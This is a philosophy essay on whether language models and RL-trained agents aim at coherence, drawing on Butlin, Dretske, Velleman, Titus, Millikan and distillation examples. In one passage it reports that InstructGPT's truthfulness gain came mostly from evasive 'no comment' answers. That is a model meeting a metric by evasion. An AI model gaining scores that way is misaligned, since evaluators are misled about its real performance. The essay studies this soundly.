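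But the first digit of a lever's number only records part of a choice, whereas counting the girls makes the model more likely to answer correctly. The model's later calculations use what it has written, and training rewards it for writing things that they can use. The token description therefore captures a real feature of how reasoning models succeed. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin (2024) draws a similar conclusion about chatbots such as ChatGPT. On Butlin's account, training with rewards makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, although that training proceeds one prompt at a time.

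That last qualification limits how far ahead such a model has learned to act. Suppose a reply that asks the user a clarifying question scores 2, the better answer it makes possible in the next turn scores 9, and answering at once scores 6. If developers train on single replies, training favors answering at once, because 6 is more than 2. If they train on whole conversations with a discount of 0.9, training favors the question, because its total is 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1.

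Within one reply, though, coherence can now play a part it couldn't in pre-training. A model might begin its accounts summary by listing the costs for each quarter, which makes it easier to keep the later paragraphs consistent. If raters prefer consistent summaries, some of the resulting reinforcement goes to writing the list. A base model would write such a list only where human writers tend to, but after this training the model writes it partly because it helps make the whole summary consistent.

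How much of a model's writing it produces as an agent depends on how much training with rewards has changed it. For Butlin, a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of what it does. Most of a lightly post-trained model's coherence may come from copying, in which case the model would be an agent in only a small part of what it writes.

### Training over many turns

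In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained models on whole tasks instead of single replies. A coding model might open a file, change it, run the tests, read the error message and try again, and then a program would check the result. Each message changes what the model sees next, so the comparison with a bandit fails even if a whole message counts as one action. The model's inputs also include things it didn't write, such as the error message. Models trained this way meet Butlin's conditions much more clearly than chatbots trained on single replies.

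Training may make an AI more coherent without making coherence its aim. Suppose an agent keeps notes during a long coding task and is rewarded only for passing the tests. If its notes say that a function returns a list when it really returns a number, later steps will go wrong. Training will therefore give credit for notes that agree with the code, but in this case coherence is a means to the reward for passing the tests.

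In the key game, suppose the door stops earning points after the system has learned values of 10 for the door and 9 for the key. As learning continues, the door's value falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the next three games. The key's value stays at 9 for one game, then falls to 6.75 and 4.5, on its way to zero. If picking up the key had also earned 2 points of its own, its value would settle at 2 instead. Similarly, further training should wear away an agent's consistency where it no longer helps the agent pass the tests, unless the training also rewards consistency itself.

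A means can still be a subordinate aim. A chess player who wants to capture the queen only to reach checkmate is still aiming at the queen, but will give up the capture when there is a quicker win. An agent that learned to be consistent to pass tests might aim at coherence in this way. This would be very different from Velleman's constitutive aim, which is present in every action and can't be dropped when it stops being useful.

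Developers can also make coherence part of what they reward. A grader might compare the agent's final report with a log of what it did and lower the score for any disagreement. Coherence can be an end under one reward and a means under another in the same training run, so it would be misleading to ask which it is for agents in general.

### Why learning and not design

Dretske and Butlin both require learning for action, and Dennett (1991) asked why in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. Evolution and engineering can also match an animal's or a machine's internal states to its surroundings and to suitable behaviour. If the match is equally good, it isn't obvious why its origin should decide whether the behaviour counts as action.

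A quick answer is that, without the learning requirement, far too many things would be agents. Engineers build a thermostat so that one of its internal states correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. Dretske's example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Neither the thermostat nor the plant seems to be governed by thought. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, because it identifies the cases we want to exclude without explaining why learning should be the criterion.

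Butlin finds more of a reason for Dretske's requirement in the idea of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. An autonomous system is partly independent of what its designers knew, or of the information that went into its original form. The thermostat does only what its makers worked out in advance. Butlin admits that this does not fully justify the requirement, but accepts it for the sake of argument.

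Autonomy doesn't neatly separate learning from design. A chess program with hand-written rules can search through possible moves and find a sacrifice that its programmers never foresaw. Its success goes beyond their knowledge, and it chooses the sacrifice for the sake of what follows, but it hasn't learned anything. Butlin says that systems which only plan with a model supplied by the programmer have little autonomy. That seems fair for a system that solves a simple maze, but less so for one that plays chess.

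People choose the standard of success in both cases, since programmers decided that the chess program should look for checkmate and people also choose the reward in reinforcement learning. A better reason to distinguish the two is that the reward has changed the learning system, so that it now acts as it does because acting that way succeeded in the past, while a rule that a programmer writes down has no such past. This is a reason to treat learning as special, but not to say that the chess program has no aim at all.

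Dennett disagreed with Dretske more deeply about whether people's minds have a meaning that derives from nothing else. Dennett never believed they do, and he noted that Dretske drew a sharp contrast between people and computers. If human aims also derive from a process of selection that did not operate for our benefit, then an AI's aims coming from its makers is no reason to deny that they are real.

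Some systems learn how to pursue goals that a designer gave them. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues built a virtual town with 25 characters. At each step, software gave a language model one character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and asked what the character should do. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents, even though people wrote their goals, because memory and periodic reflection let them learn which actions serve those goals.

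The experiment also shows why it matters which system we say has the goal. The party was the goal of one character, made up of a language model, its memories and its instructions, rather than of the language model itself, which also ran other characters.

### Reasoning in the moment

All these accounts explain an aim by a system's history. One could instead look at what the system is doing now, and count it as acting if its behaviour results from reasoning about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar standard theory, on which an action is intentional because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. The entry adds that some beings seem to be genuine agents without being capable of intentional action. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also proposes that the essential property of agents is something they can do now, which is to model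 what would happen if they acted in different ways.

Butlin objects that such accounts make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN. Neither reasons much before producing an output, but DQN makes the moves it does because they lead to reward later, and AlexNet's answers can't be explained that way. The objection will persuade only those who already think DQN is an agent. A defender of present reasoning could reply that DQN has well-trained reflexes and that a system must consider the consequences of its actions to be an agent.

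A third option is to look only at present behaviour and ignore history and reasoning. The forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* says that an AI wants something, "in the behaviorist sense", if it keeps turning back toward a target whatever obstacles it meets. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to speak of its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

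By this test, it matters how steadily a system keeps to its target. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models cannot sustain coherent goals as normal agents can, because they inherit the models' hallucinations and unpredictability, even with an external memory. On Butlin's view, an agent that loses track of its goal may still have one, just as a player who blunders is still trying to win. *Position* also dates from early 2025, and its argument may apply less well to later agents, because training on long tasks rewards models for keeping to a goal.

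Reasoning does play an important role in Butlin's theory. Some reinforcement learners are "model-based", meaning they learn what each action leads to and search ahead before they act. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of the states predicted to follow each action and another of the rewards predicted in each state. In the key game, it would compare taking the key and opening the door, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, with taking the coin, worth 4.

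The two systems behave differently once the door stops giving a reward. The system that learned from temporal-difference errors keeps taking the useless key for four more games, until its estimate of the key's value has fallen to about 2.8. A model-based system that has recorded the change calculates 0 for the key and 4 for the coin, and takes the coin in the next game. Its choice is partly caused by what it now expects to happen. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead in this way can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

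Language models seem well placed to do the same. In 2022 Butlin imagined a chatbot that had learned from human dialogue to predict how a user would respond to each thing it might say. It would also need to evaluate the conversations that could follow, and to choose its words using both its predictions and its evaluations. Some current models write out such considerations before they act, for example that changing a function will break another part of the program. If such a model keeps its notes accurate because it expects errors in them to cause trouble later, it is consistent for a reason. But it might write that errors will cause trouble simply because programmers write such sentences, while some learned habit keeps the notes accurate.

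A system can act for reasons and still not want anything. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains Butlin's argument for this through Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios but sees no point in their being on. Butlin concludes that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning. A system must also acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads a person to give up one of two conflicting ambitions. The characters in the virtual town fail this second condition because they reflect on their memories without revising the goals their designers wrote.

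This bears on Velleman's theory, in which agents *want* to make sense to themselves. If Butlin is right about desire, a system can want coherence only if some process already tends to bring its desires into line with one another. Butlin lists a single reward signal that shapes all of a system's desires as one such process, so a model trained with rewards may come closer to meeting this condition than the characters in the town did.

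## The argument that a text predictor only imitates

Training with rewards can lead a model to write consistently because consistency pays off later. But a model that has only learned to predict what people wrote may produce prose that is just as consistent. If so, a reader can't tell from the prose alone whether the model aims at coherence. In full, the argument runs:

1. The people who wrote the training text mostly aimed at coherence.
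2. A system that predicts their text well will produce coherent text, whether or not it has that aim itself.
3. The writers' aims, together with the system's fit to their text, fully explain why its own text is coherent.
4. So the coherence of its text is no reason to ascribe the aim to the system.

The conclusion doesn't say that the system lacks the aim. It removes one kind of evidence, and there might still be better evidence in the system's training or its internal workings. In terms of odds,

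odds of an aim after seeing the text = odds before × P(coherent text, given the aim) / P(coherent text, given no aim)

If a good predictor writes coherently 95% of the time whether or not it has the aim, coherent text doesn't change the odds that it has the aim. A critic therefore needs to find cases where the text is much more or much less likely with the aim than without it.

### Titus on borrowed meaning

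The strongest published argument of this kind is about understanding, not aims. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) considers systems that learn from statistics about which words occur together, from early word-vector programs to ChatGPT. Their output looks meaningful, but Titus thinks understanding requires more. Under Titus's Functioning Criterion, a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help causally explain how those states change and what the system does.

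Titus thinks a simpler account, the Statistical Hypothesis, fits these systems better. People use words meaningfully, so the positions of words in text correlate closely with what the words mean. A system that tracks only the positions will still produce text that looks meaningful. On this account, its behaviour "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use" without reproducing those capacities.

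One of Titus's examples comes from a psychology experiment. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken, a former philosophy student and concerned with social justice. They tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Bhatia found that three word-vector programs, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, produce the same result. Bhatia averaged the numbers for the words in the description and in each possible answer, and "feminist bank teller" came out closer to the description than "bank teller" did. Bhatia suggested that something similar may underlie human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", so the programs can produce this result without understanding what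 a feminist is.

Titus takes seriously the possibility that learning to predict text has made some systems sensitive to meaning. One way to test this is causal abstraction analysis. Researchers propose a simple causal model of how a network does a task, look for parts of the network that match the model's variables, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as the model predicts. Geiger and colleagues had some success with this method on BERT, an earlier language model. Titus objects that they had first trained BERT on hand-labelled sentences to detect the very structure they were looking for. They would also need to show that a causal model based on word statistics explains the network less well.

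Titus also doubts that human feedback made ChatGPT sensitive to meaning. InstructGPT, a related model trained in a similar way, scored about twice as high for truthfulness as GPT-3, but nearly all of the gain came from evasive answers such as "I have no comment". This is evidence about one early model, and developers now use far more training with rewards. But the Functioning Criterion doesn't depend on how well any particular model performs.

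### From understanding to aims

Applied to aims, the Functioning Criterion is that a system aims at coherence only if the coherence of a continuation helps explain why the system produces it. The corresponding version of the Statistical Hypothesis is that the system produces the continuation because it is likely, and that it is likely because people write coherently. Coherent text usually fits both explanations, as meaningful text does in Titus's argument.

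But part of Titus's case depends on the gap between words and the world. To judge whether Linda is a typical feminist, a person must be sensitive to what would make someone a feminist, which no amount of word-counting guarantees. Coherence is a relation between sentences, so this gap affects it less. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text bear on one another, from referential semantics, which concerns what they are about. Søgaard suspects that sceptics such as Titus mean to deny only the referential kind. If so, they can accept that a model works out which sentences conflict.

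Even a system that met the Functioning Criterion might not aim at coherence. A dishonest witness who wants to confuse a jury needs an excellent sense of what contradicts what. Understanding requires sensitivity to meaning, but aiming at coherence also requires the system to use that sensitivity consistently to make its output more coherent.

Failing the criterion would not rule out an aim either. A frog's visual cells respond to small dark moving things, but the snap they trigger is for getting food. A model might likewise detect inconsistency only through crude statistical signs, and training might still have kept the mechanism because it made text consistent. Evidence that the model uses word statistics would then show how it detects inconsistency, but not what the detection is for. Titus's argument is therefore weaker against aims than against understanding.

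Titus's appeal to simplicity also has a problem. "Sensitive to the statistics of text" describes any successful predictor, including one that works out what a passage means in order to predict how it continues. The Statistical Hypothesis is simpler only if some simpler process can do the job. Titus identifies such a process for the Linda problem. For summaries, Titus suggests that a model can rely on repeated terms, opening sentences and phrases such as "I will argue that". These cues would help it find an article's main point, but they wouldn't help it check whether a figure in the fourth paragraph agrees with one in the first.

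### The octopus and the missing intentions

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach a stronger conclusion than Titus. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what someone intends to communicate by it. The octopus in their thought experiment, which taps the islanders' telegraph cable, has access only to the form.

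One islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Nothing like it has come up before, so the octopus supposedly can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus could represent, but they point out that a sufficiently intelligent listener might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

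The catapult matters less for coherence. The octopus could reply that the invention sounds useful and ask how far it throws, and the conversation would be coherent even if the octopus had no idea what a catapult was. It would also have to remember what it had said, so that it didn't claim on Monday to have run out of rope and offer to lend some on Tuesday. The octopus presumably wants to pass for an islander, so it has a reason to stay consistent. The thought experiment thus includes an agent with an aim, and whether a language model has one is in dispute.

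Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, focus on the intentions that language models lack. They imagine that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window", while everyone else can see what it is. They expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on what she intended, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports bat.

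These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one implicitly if the thought she wants to express explains her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind, because developers train them to predict tokens at every stage of training. In their view, if models have any implicit intentions, they intend only to predict the missing token, and readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Readers might do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like an English sentence.

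If this is right, a model's text is, strictly speaking, neither coherent nor incoherent. "Costs rose in every quarter" and "costs fell in the spring" contradict each other only if they mean something, so the contradiction in the accounts summary would exist only in the reader's interpretation, and a model could hardly aim to avoid it.

However, several steps in this argument are doubtful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true of the initial vector, but Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network then updates it using the surrounding words. By the later layers, the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves can be quite different from the one in a passage about cricket. The claim that training is prediction from start to finish also leaves out reinforcement learning.

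Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but gives the words very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether anyone could understand their output. But if "rose" meant *fell* and "fell" meant *rose* in this community, "costs rose in every quarter" would still contradict "costs fell in the spring". If the community's writers aim at coherence and still produce the same texts, their statements must mostly contradict each other in the same places as ours. The example therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to coherence, though it may show that a model's weights don't determine what its words refer to.

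### What good prediction requires

The imitation argument assumes that a system can predict coherent writers without sharing their aim. This would be easy to accept if the system only stored what people had written, but a language model can't work that way. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers of 500 words. Only a tiny fraction of them make sense, but that fraction is still far too large for any collection of text to contain. A new company's accounts, for example, will almost certainly need a summary that nobody has written.

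Søgaard adds that most models can memorise only a small part of the text they did train on. Someone who has forgotten the Shakespeare sonnet containing "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" has to work out what would fit when asked to complete the line. Models are usually in the same position, so they need a strategy other than recall.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. In reply to this view, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting text. To predict a physics textbook, for example, it helps to have some grasp of physics. They describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The opening move sends an Othello game into one of four regions of possible play, and researchers left one region out of the training data.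 The model played just as well there, so it can't have been repeating stored games. (Later researchers suggested that it selects moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, but those rules also had to work in new positions.)

Similarly, to predict careful accountants well, a system may need to work out what their aim at coherence requires in each new case. This undermines any version of the imitation argument that treats prediction as shallow, but not the version stated above, because a system can work out what coherence requires without aiming at it. In the same way, a detective can work out a burglar's next move without wanting to steal.

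### What a mimic does after a slip

Pure prediction can also make a system behave differently from one that aims at coherence. Suppose that 80% of the writers in the training text are careful and contradict themselves in 2% of passages. The other 20% are careless and do so in 30%. A model that doesn't yet know which kind of writer it is continuing should expect a contradiction in the next passage with probability

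0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076

Software usually selects tokens partly at random, so the model will occasionally write a contradiction itself. To a pure predictor, this is evidence about the writer:

probability that the writer is careless = 0.06 / 0.076 ≈ 0.79

probability of another contradiction ≈ 0.21 × 0.02 + 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24

The slip raises the chance of another contradiction from 7.6% to 24%. A system that aimed at coherence would have no reason to become more careless after a mistake, and would have some reason to correct it.

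There is evidence that networks estimate what kind of source produced a text. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences from hidden processes. The networks' internal states developed the geometry expected if the networks kept the best possible estimate of the process's state.

Coherence after a slip is evidence of a real aim if a model that aims at coherence recovers more often than one that only imitates it. Suppose the first avoids a further contradiction 95% of the time after a slip, and the second 76% of the time. One passage without a further contradiction would multiply the odds of an aim by only 1.25, but ten such passages, each after a slip in a separate report, would multiply them by about nine.

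The evidence counts only against the kind of mimic just described. A model may also have learned to correct its slips from text in which writers corrected their own. Published reports rarely contain such corrections, because writers usually fix mistakes before publication, but transcripts and online discussions do contain them. How strongly a model's correction counts against imitation therefore depends on how common similar corrections were in its training text.

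### Where an ability comes from and how it works

The claim that the writers' aims *fully* explain a model's coherence is easier to challenge. Children learn to tell a coherent story largely from adults, who ask what happened next and object when the dog in the story changes its name. The adults' aims explain much of why the child's stories become coherent, but nobody concludes from this that a ten-year-old isn't trying to tell a coherent story.

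Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about understanding. Human minds also rely heavily on learning patterns, so if that ruled out genuine understanding, people wouldn't have it either. What matters is what training enables a system to do.

A defender of the imitation argument can answer that we have other grounds for ascribing aims to people. Titus lists several grounds for ascribing understanding to them: we have a vast amount of evidence from their behaviour, each of us knows our own case, and human brains are alike. For a language model, we have mostly its text, and it doesn't share our evolutionary history.

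*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) questions this asymmetry. It argues that if a system were indistinguishable from a conscious person in every interaction, denying it equal standing would rest on assumptions about its origin or inner nature that we don't normally check in other people. That is true, but we have good reason to assume that other people are built as we are. Still, the answer keeps the imitation argument from implying that children have no aims, since it claims only that coherent text is not evidence by itself.

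However, a model's fit to its training text doesn't fully explain its coherence, because fit describes how well the model predicts but not how it does so. When the model writes a new summary, something in the network must produce a consistent figure in the fourth paragraph. A complete explanation would describe how that mechanism works, whereas the writers' aims can explain only how it arose.

Post-training weakens the claim further, because reward can make consistency more common than it was in the writers' text. The writers' aims then can't fully explain how the mechanism arose. The aims of the raters, who preferred consistent answers, may also help explain it. But explaining where the mechanism came from doesn't rule out an aim in the model, just as the shepherds' wishes don't rule out a drive to herd in the collie.

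The imitation argument needs only the weaker claim that nothing we know about a model's mechanism requires it to include an aim. This may well be true of many models, but it depends on what researchers have found inside them, and we can't settle it in advance by pointing to the aims of the people who wrote the training text.

### Selection at second hand

Heylighen explains more precisely what a model might take over from the writers of its training text. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that rejects a bad option before it can do harm. An animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid being poisoned. Its sense of taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise work through the deaths of animals that ate such berries.

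Heylighen thinks text generation works similarly. At each step, a model selects from an enormous number of possible words by how probable they are, and the probabilities reflect the values of the people who wrote the training text. A model asked to continue "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write "a type of motor sport", because people don't write that. The same applies to coherence. When an author deletes a sentence that conflicts with an earlier one, the deleted sentence never reaches the training text, so the model learns to give similar sentences a low probability and in effect filters them out as the author did.

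This makes the idea of imitation more exact, but as Cojocariu's example of the hungry frog showed, a trained model doesn't suffer from its own mistakes as an animal does, which weakens the comparison with taste. Heylighen accepts a difference of this kind, saying that models have "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", and calls them "allotelic", meaning that they can form goals only in the service of a goal that a user has set.

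In Heylighen's view, inherent values come from living things' need to sustain themselves. This seems too demanding a condition for aiming at coherence. Someone who spends an evening removing inconsistencies from the history of an imaginary country is plainly aiming at coherence, although nobody's survival depends on it. Heylighen could answer that such interests grow out of older drives that did serve survival. That would be a theory of where human aims come from, and showing that no aim could arise in another way would take a further argument. Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, so the presence or absence of selection alone can't separate acquired preferences from inherent values.

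A more useful part of Heylighen's distinction is that inherent values remain in force outside interactions with users. Preferences that a model picks up from many writers should vary with the prompt. Heylighen observes that a model's answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values, and regards this as a strength because it lets the model adapt. But such a model would be coherent only within each conversation. If a model kept to one outlook even when prompts invited it to drop that outlook, its behavior would be harder to explain by preferences picked up from many writers.

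### Novelists and actors

A novelist can work out extremely well what a jealous husband would do without being jealous of anyone, and an actor can convey a character's wish for revenge without wanting revenge. Working out what an aim requires and acting accordingly is therefore not the same as having the aim. A language model that predicts what a careful accountant would write might likewise lack the accountant's aims.

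This argument is harder to apply to coherence, because novelists usually have that aim themselves. If a character tells lies and loses track of them, the novelist writes contradictions on purpose and chooses ones that the detective can notice later. The novelist's own aim shows in how the whole book fits together, including the parts that don't make sense on their own.

A base model can also write a lying character whose contradictions a detective later discovers, since many novels do this. But a novelist who notices a real plot hole has a reason to fix it, even if most such novels have holes. Pre-training gives a model no such reason, because the best predictor repeats writers' mistakes as often as writers make them.

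Some aims are also hard to imitate without having them. An actor playing a chess champion on film can follow a script for every move. But if the actor has to stay in character and beat a real opponent, the opponent's moves are unscripted, so the actor has to look for good replies and recover from mistakes. The actor is then trying to win at chess, whatever the reason for the performance. That aim is the actor's own, although it is subordinate, since the actor would lose on purpose if the director asked.

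A model writing a long report is in some ways like this actor, because it has no text to copy the right continuation from and its own earlier words limit what it can say next. But the actor chooses moves in order to win. If Butlin is right, a base model hasn't learned to choose words for the sake of what follows, so it is closer to someone who can say at each turn what a champion would probably play but isn't trying to win. A model that developers have rewarded for consistent reports is closer to the actor. The fact that it began by imitating people is a poor reason to deny that it is trying to be consistent.

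The comparison with actors also raises the question of whose aim coherence would be. Murray Shanahan and others have described chatbots as playing roles. A human actor has a life offstage, where we can find out what he or she really wants, but a model's every reply may belong to some role, including its replies to questions about itself. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that a chatbot playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem it wrote for someone else the day before. Coherence could then be the aim of one character, like the party in the virtual town, and not of the network that produces all the characters.

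In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan holds that we can speak of a difference between conscious behaviour and a perfect imitation of it only if the difference could show up publicly, in behaviour or in the mechanisms behind it. This seems a reasonable demand for aims too. A novelist who writes about a jealous husband behaves differently from a jealous man once the writing stops. If a model only plays a coherent writer, there should be some situation in which its own tendencies differ from the role's, or some mechanism that represents coherence as a trait of the character it is playing.

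## Whether history matters when two systems behave alike

Shanahan requires a real difference to show up in either behaviour or the mechanism behind it. Butlin disagrees, at least about agency. On Butlin's theory, two systems can always do the same thing and yet only one be an agent, because they came to do it in different ways.

Suppose someone trains a network, the learner, with rewards until it plays a game well, then records the move it makes in every situation the game can produce. They use this record as labelled data to train a second network, the mimic, by supervised learning. In the game with the key, the coin and the door, both networks pick up the key, ignore the coin and open the door. Butlin holds that only the learner is an agent.

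Neither half of Butlin's theory separates the learner from the mimic by itself. The mimic has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, as Dretske required. In a sense, it also takes the key because the key leads to the door, since that is why the learner took it and so why the label is "take the key". Butlin locates the difference in the learning process. The learner came to rate the key highly because taking it led to the door, whereas the mimic's weights changed because its answers didn't match the labels. The key's usefulness affected the mimic only through its data, so describing the mimic's moves as useful is merely an "interpretative gloss" on what it was trained to match.

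This position is coherent, but it has an awkward consequence. Butlin counts a frozen system as an agent if the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. If developers freeze both networks, neither will learn again and both will keep making the same moves, yet only one will ever count as an agent. History does matter in this way for banknotes, since even a perfect forgery is worth nothing. But a banknote has its value by convention, whereas agency seems to have more to do with what a system can do.

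### A duplicate with no past

Butlin also accepts that a person with no past would not be an agent at first. In Davidson's story of Swampman, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body is destroyed, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson wrote that the replica can't recognise his friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place".

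Davidson was concerned with the replica's missing personal past, but Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, is more concerned with its missing evolutionary past. On her view, the replica's organs work neither properly nor improperly, because they aren't for anything. Its brain is no more for thinking than for making good soup for cannibals. Millikan says the replica also lacks organs adapted for eliminating contradictions. If it said on Monday that it had never been to Paris and on Tuesday described a trip there, it wouldn't have failed at anything. Millikan concludes that it doesn't think at all.

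Millikan argues that this dispute is not only about the word "think". In her account, people are alike because they descend from common ancestors and selection has kept them similar, so psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few of them. The replica is like other people only because it is like Davidson. People generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so the replica probably does too. This inference is sound, but it has to go through Davidson because nothing connects the replica directly to people in general.

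That is a good reason to keep Swampman out of the human species. It is a weaker reason to deny that Swampman has aims, since unrelated things might share those. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives an argument better suited to traits that unrelated things share. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. These features go together because each lineage faced similar selection pressures, not because the animals inherited them from a common ancestor. Papineau thinks systems that represent things are alike for the same reason, and that a history of selection therefore makes something such a system. He grants that this history may add little to an account of how the systems work now.

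Many philosophers think that cases like Swampman refute theories of this kind. In 1976 Boorse had already imagined a population of rabbits that came together by accident, and claimed that their parts would have functions. It is also hard to believe that a replica standing in a swamp isn't trying to reach the dry bank. Dretske replied with a story about his old Tercel, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of the car, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move as the tank empties. We want to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to do anything. Dretske thinks we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way.

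The car example is a good reply to Boorse's rabbits, but Swampman is harder to dismiss. If the replica has a sensation of red, then presumably something seems red to it, and that is already a thought about something. Some defenders of selected functions therefore deny that the replica is conscious.

Papineau's other defence is that swamp creatures don't exist. He compares them to an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Such a liquid is no objection to the claim that water is H₂O, though Papineau admits that if the world contained plenty of it, water would not have turned out to be H₂O. Likewise, if swamp creatures were common, a history of selection couldn't be what all representing systems share.

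This matters for Butlin because people can build mimics but not swamp creatures. Mimics have histories, but not of learning from rewards. If there were many mimics that behaved just like agents, it would be hard to argue, in Papineau's way, that learning from rewards is what agents have in common.

Shea's reply is easier to accept than Millikan's. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that the replica's inner states have no settled content when it first appears, but thinks they acquire it as the replica deals with its surroundings and learns from feedback. They conclude that, for the same reason, a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not stop it from representing things. On Shea's view the replica would presumably gain functions piecemeal. If it burned its hand and then kept away from stoves, the avoidance would soon have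 a function, but its ability to speak French might never gain one if the replica never used it.

### A world that began fifteen years ago

A similar case bears directly on Velleman, who also has a theory of belief. According to the course handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), he holds that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A person can have this aim as an intention, but more often it works through a part of the mind that natural selection, education or training has designed to keep what the person accepts true.

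In a counterexample the handout credits to Rosen, the world came into existence fifteen years ago with its inhabitants already in it. That is long enough for their thoughts to be about the things around them, but too short for evolution to have changed them much. They clearly have beliefs, yet nothing designed their minds. The handout suggests that Velleman could deny that they have beliefs.

Velleman has a less drastic reply, because his own list includes education and training. An adult who arrived with false memories of a childhood has since had fifteen years of finding out that some of those memories are wrong. But the adult's ability to learn would still be an accident, because it had no designer. A language model is better placed here, because people designed its training procedure.

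Velleman's theory of action is less clear about such cases. Swampman leaves the swamp expecting to walk home, and does so partly because of that expectation, much like the version of Gilbert the robot whose announcements steer its behaviour. Swampman could aim at making sense to itself from the first minute if such an aim is just a drive that now guides what one does, but not if the drive needs a designer, as the unconscious version of the aim at truth does.

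### A student trained on a teacher's reports

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher learned from rewards to write consistent reports, while the smaller student only learned to predict the teacher's text. The student would then be much like Butlin's mimic, though its behavior wouldn't match the teacher's exactly, and by Butlin's reasoning it wouldn't be an agent.

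The student may still have acquired functions. According to Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, the central insight of Millikan's approach was her use of copying. Habits can be copied too. Suppose rewards taught the teacher to begin each summary by listing each quarter's costs, because summaries with this list were more often consistent. The student picks up the habit from the teacher's text, much as people pick up "Pass the salt" from one another. There is a good case that the habit keeps its function of making summaries consistent.

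However, the student gets only text and has to find its own way of producing more like it. It doesn't inherit the mechanism that produced the habit, the way a puppy inherits the genes that built its parents' hearts. It is more like an apprentice baker who folds the dough exactly as the master does. Bakers pass on this way of folding because it makes better bread, so the folding has a function, but the apprentice may only be trying to copy the master. A student that has only matched its teacher seems best described in the same way, as having picked up the habit and its function without the aim that went with them.

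The description fits less well if developers select which reports the student sees. Suppose the teacher writes 100 reports:

| Report begins with | Written | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| A list of costs | 60 | 54 |
| No list | 40 | 16 |

A student trained on all 100 of the teacher's reports will begin with a list about 60% of the time. If developers discard the inconsistent reports, 54 of the remaining 70 begin with a list, so the student will do so about 77% of the time. Lists are then more common than in the teacher's writing because they led to consistent reports.

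Now suppose the student wrote the 100 reports itself. Keeping a model's successful attempts and training it on them is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a consistent report *x* earns a reward *r*(*x*) of 1 and any other report earns 0, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes *x*, then

gradient of the average reward = average of *r*(*x*) × gradient of log *q*(*x*)

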